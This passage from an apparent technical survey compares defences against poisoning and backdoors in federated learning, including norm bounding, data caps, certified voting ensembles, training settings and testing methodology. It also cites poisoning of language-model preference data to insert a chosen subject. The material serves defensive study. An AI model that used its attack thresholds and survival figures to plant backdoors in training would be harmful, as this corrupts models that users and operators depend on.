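Norm bounding raises the number of clients an attack needs, because an attacker who cannot send larger updates has to send more of them. It also takes less computation than Multi-Krum, because the server measures each update once instead of comparing every update with every other. In a round with 5,000 clients, that means 5,000 measurements instead of about 12.5 million comparisons. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding protected accuracy about as well as rules that need more computation, so they question whether production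 systems need anything more elaborate. Their evidence covers only untargeted attacks, and Lai and colleagues found that some backdoors got past norm bounding.

A cap on each client's data similarly raises the number of clients an attacker needs for data poisoning. Suppose 5,000 honest clients hold 20 examples each, and the server weights each client by its number of examples. An attacker who wants 10% of the total weight needs about 11,100 poisoned examples. One client could supply them all if there were no cap, but with a cap of 100 examples per client, the attacker needs 112 clients.

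Shejwalkar and colleagues tested hostile clients with between one and 10,000 times as much data as an average client. Under robust aggregation rules, clients with up to 100 times the average had a negligible effect on accuracy. Under plain averaging, they call the effect negligible in one passage and "non-trivial" on some datasets in another. They conclude that capping each client's data can be highly effective even without a sophisticated aggregation rule, but relying on a cap is safer if the server also bounds the size of updates.

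The client's own software has to apply the cap, so the cap does nothing against a model poisoner. Institutions can check their customers' contributions themselves. In simulations with 50 institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that hostile customers had no effect on accuracy even under plain averaging, whether they were concentrated in a few institutions or spread across all 50.

Lai and colleagues object that such studies report averages over all clients, which can hide serious harm to some. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time on 100 clients and 2% of the time on the other 900. The average success rate is about 11%, which makes the defence look good even though 100 clients have almost no protection. This is a fair objection, and defenders can address it by also reporting results for the worst-affected clients, as long as they define that group without using the attack's success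 on it.

### Limits on the number of clients

Attestation and account checks make an attack more expensive, because an attacker who cannot use fake clients has to pay for genuine phones. Lachnit and Karame compare federated learning to an open-source project that anyone can join, because nobody can easily hold clients accountable for what they contribute. Requiring people to log in would help, but they would lose their anonymity.

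Selecting more clients per round makes it less likely that hostile clients will dominate a round by chance. Allouah and colleagues show that the number selected also affects how cautious the aggregation rule has to be. A robust rule is set to withstand a certain number of hostile updates, and a safe setting is well above the average number per round. In one experiment, 15 of 150 clients were hostile and the server selected 26 per round for 500 rounds. An average round would include two or three hostile clients, but the researchers set the rule to withstand 11, or 42% of the updates, to be 99% sure of covering the worst round.

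When the server selects more clients per round, it can prepare for a smaller percentage of hostile ones. If 10% of clients in a large system are hostile and the server selects 369 per round, the same method gives a setting of about 18%. The lasting error that hostile clients can cause is roughly proportional to this percentage, so that error falls by more than half. Selecting even more clients reduces the error only slightly and requires more communication.

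Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, under plain averaging, model poisoning did more damage when the server selected more clients per round. This was because larger rounds were more likely to include a hostile client, and one was enough to stop the model from learning.

### Voting among separate models

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that no attacker can change the model's answer to a particular input with up to a given number of poisoned examples. Experiments can show that an attack works with 250 poisoned examples, but not that every possible attack with 50 would fail.

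*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by voting. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of many groups based only on its content. The defender trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every input. An attacker who adds or deletes an example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Training has to be exactly repeatable, because otherwise a model retrained on the same group could vote differently.

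Suppose 900 models look at a road sign, and 600 vote "stop" while 300 vote "speed limit". Each changed vote can take one from "stop" and give one to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 300 by two. After 150 changes, the vote is tied at 450 each. No attack that adds or deletes fewer than 150 examples can overturn the result. In general, if the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the certificate is

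$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so it might change two votes. The vote of 600 to 300 is therefore safe only against fewer than 75 alterations.

The vote also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection assumes the trigger would not fool the models without any poisoning.

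Levine and Feizi's results show the cost in accuracy. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions against which at least half of the test images are certified:

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified additions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
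| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well for digits, which a model can start to recognise from very few examples. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 digits, individual models were right only half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. With 250 models, each trained on 200 photographs, individual models were right 35% of the time, so the votes were too divided to give large certificates. Even the best CIFAR-10 result covers only nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%.

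Better voting schemes may not improve these figures by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models. But Wang and colleagues point out that if the lethal dose conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible. A large improvement would then have to come from models that need less data.

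### Fewer models, larger certificates

Defenders can certify predictions against more changes if the attacker can change only the labels, because the models can then share what they learn from all the images without using the labels. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.0% accuracy.

These certificates assume the worst case, in which a single changed label changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and each would need 70 changed labels to switch its vote. Counting votes alone certifies the result against at most three changed labels, but an attacker would need to change 210 just to force a tie.

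On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same kind. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changes, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that defenders may not need to divide the data into so many parts. That seems right for the models they studied, but Levine and Feizi's median of 392 came from 1,000 models of a different kind, so ten models are not always better. The new calculation also covers only changed labels and is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks only approximate.

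Voting defences fail when there is too little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items. When an attacker could alter both labels and links, there were too few of either to form more than about ten groups, and the defence could certify hardly any predictions against even one alteration.

Voting among models can also help against attacks far larger than those it is certified to stop. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that alters 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer, to make a language model bring up a chosen subject. With Starbucks as the subject, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against 20 models that voted on each token. A simple vote among 20 models could certify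 protection against at most ten poisoned examples. The extra protection may come from dividing the data, which left the share of poison in each group about the same but cut the number of poisoned examples in each to a twentieth of the total. This would weaken backdoors if they depend on the number of poisoned examples, as experiments on language models suggest.

### Voting among groups of clients

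These certificates do not carry over directly to federated learning, because one hostile client can poison any number of its own examples. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the clients into groups instead of dividing the data. Each group trains its own shared model, and the models vote. A hostile client can affect only its own group, so it can change at most one vote, however large its update and however much data it poisons. The certificate therefore holds up to a certain number of hostile clients.

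In one test, researchers divided 1,000 clients that held handwritten digits into 500 groups, each with one vote on a digit's label. If 100 clients were hostile, they could reach at most 100 groups, so a label was safe if it led by more than 200 votes. At least 81% of test digits were certain to get the right label under any attack by those clients.

The certificate depends on the number of groups, not the number of clients. Suppose a system has ten million phones in 500 groups of 20,000. Even a unanimous vote certifies against at most 250 hostile phones, and controlling that many would cost an attacker $6,250 at $25 per phone. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones would have 1,000, and the operator would need at least 2,000 groups to certify against that many. Small systems have too few clients to form many groups. Ten hospitals in five pairs have only five votes, which certify against at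 most two hostile hospitals.

Cao and colleagues argue that training need not be more work for the clients, since each one trains only one model and a smaller group may need fewer rounds. But making a prediction requires storing and running all the models, and phones have limited memory. Accuracy also drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 74.2% on CIFAR-10 for an earlier ensemble of this kind, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

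Group voting also depends on account checks. *FLCert* assigns clients to groups by their user IDs, which clients cannot change after registration. An attacker who can register 1,000 accounts can still affect up to 1,000 groups.

### Training settings

Defenders can weaken a backdoor by changing the training settings, which affect how well it takes hold and how long it lasts. Lachnit and Karame tested this against four recent attacks, with 10 of 100 clients hostile and 10 clients selected per round. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest success rate of three of the attacks by 32 to 52 percentage points, but that of the fourth, A3FL, by only 4. A learning rate of 0.2 gave most of the benefit with about the same ordinary accuracy as 0.05.

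Using smaller batches, so that each client trains on fewer examples per step, also helped. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 lowered the highest success rate by 4 to 67 points for three of the attacks and changed ordinary accuracy by less than a point. Higher momentum, which carries more of each training step over to the next, was a poor tradeoff because it lowered the success rates by 6 to 27 points but could reduce ordinary accuracy by as much as 25 points.

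Choosing the settings together worked even better. Without any other defence, the best combination lowered A3FL's success rate by up to 20.9 points and cut its lifespan by up to 98.6%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. When the server also used the FoolsGold defence, good settings lowered another attack's success rate by up to 59.9 points.

The server has to announce these settings, so an attacker can adapt to them. When honest clients used a learning rate of 0.1, one attack gained about 11 points by using 0.2. Lachnit and Karame found that the honest clients' settings limited such gains. The server can't rely on giving each client different settings to make them unpredictable. When the researchers tried random settings, the model failed to learn in four of six tests.

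Hostile clients can exploit the random noise in honest clients' updates. Allouah and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that honest clients can reduce this noise by taking more training steps per round. In their experiments, accuracy under strong attacks improved as the number of steps rose from 5 to 35.

Lachnit and Karame kept the hostile share of clients at 10%, so they did not measure how many more clients an attacker would need. A rough calculation suggests that shortening a backdoor's lifespan could greatly raise that number. Suppose the server selects 50 clients per round, a single hostile update can plant a backdoor, and the attacker wants a 90% chance that a backdoor will survive until training ends. The attacker needs about 0.05% of the clients if a backdoor lasts 100 rounds, but 2.3%, or about 50 times as many, if it lasts two.

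### Closing the gap between too small and too large

A defender can also try to remove backdoors from the model itself, for instance by training it further on a small set of clean data. This raises the minimum change an attacker must make within a client, because only strong backdoors survive. Robust aggregation rules and outlier detection set a maximum by blocking changes that are too large.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that defenders need both further training and outlier detection. Suppose further training removes any backdoor whose updates differ from honest ones by less than 3 units, and outlier detection blocks any that differ by more than 5. An attacker can still succeed by aiming for 4. If the defender can strengthen the training until it removes backdoors with differences of up to 5, no backdoor can get past both defenses.

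The researchers gave their attacker every advantage, including the ability to see all the honest updates before sending any hostile ones. Attacks designed on this principle broke 13 existing defences with between one and four hostile clients out of 20. The best three combinations of removal and robust aggregation withstood every attack tested. This is encouraging, but Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that the gap is completely closed, and a later attack might succeed. The server also needs clean data, such as 2,000 images in one of their main settings, which not every operator has.

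*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the need for a large clean dataset. Each client looks for suspicious examples in its own data and trains a small model to imitate them. The server combines these models, generates likely triggers and trains the shared model to stop responding to them. The method cut attack success rates to as low as 3.9%. However, it assumes that hostile clients will poison their data but otherwise follow instructions, even when this helps the server reconstruct their trigger. A model poisoner would have no reason to provide that help.

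### Testing against a realistic minimum

A defence that stops eight hostile clients out of 20 may be excellent, but few attackers could control such a share of a large system. The table converts some common assumptions into phones, for a system of ten million clients and a price of $25 each:

| Source | Hostile clients assumed | Share | Equivalent among ten million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, largest test | 8 of 20 | 40% | 4 million | $100 million |
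| Lachnit and Karame | 10 of 100 | 10% | 1 million | $25 million |
| Fenaux and colleagues, smallest successful attack | 1 of 20 | 5% | 500,000 | $12.5 million |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | A ceiling | 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | A ceiling | 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 |

In a consortium of 20 hospitals, the number of dishonest hospitals an attack needs matters more than the share. An attack that needs only one is a serious warning because one dishonest hospital is conceivable, whereas an attack that needs eight would require a conspiracy. Reporting both the number and the share lets readers judge which kind of system a result applies to.

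High rates of hostile clients remain normal in research. Lachnit and Karame reviewed the settings of 15 backdoor attacks from leading conferences. Eight gave the attacker a fixed share of clients, from 1% to 30%. The other seven put a hostile client into every round, every second round or every tenth round. Only one of the 15 used as many as 1,000 clients. In 2026, Wehbi and colleagues still tested with up to 40% of clients hostile.

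Testing at low rates takes more work. A researcher needs to simulate at least 10,000 clients for one client to be 0.01% of the total. If the server selects 50 per round for 500 rounds, that client will appear 2.5 times on average, and in about 8% of runs it will never appear. One run is therefore weak evidence, so researchers need to repeat the experiment many times and report how much the results vary.

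To measure how much a defence raises the minimum, researchers also have to vary the attacker's budget instead of fixing it. They could report the largest number of clients or examples with which the attack failed and the smallest with which it worked, with and without the defence. Lachnit and Karame describe a tool by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that does something similar for ordinary training. It searches for safer settings by estimating how much of a dataset an attacker would have to poison. Its simple attacker does not adapt to the defence, so one that does adapt might need to poison less.
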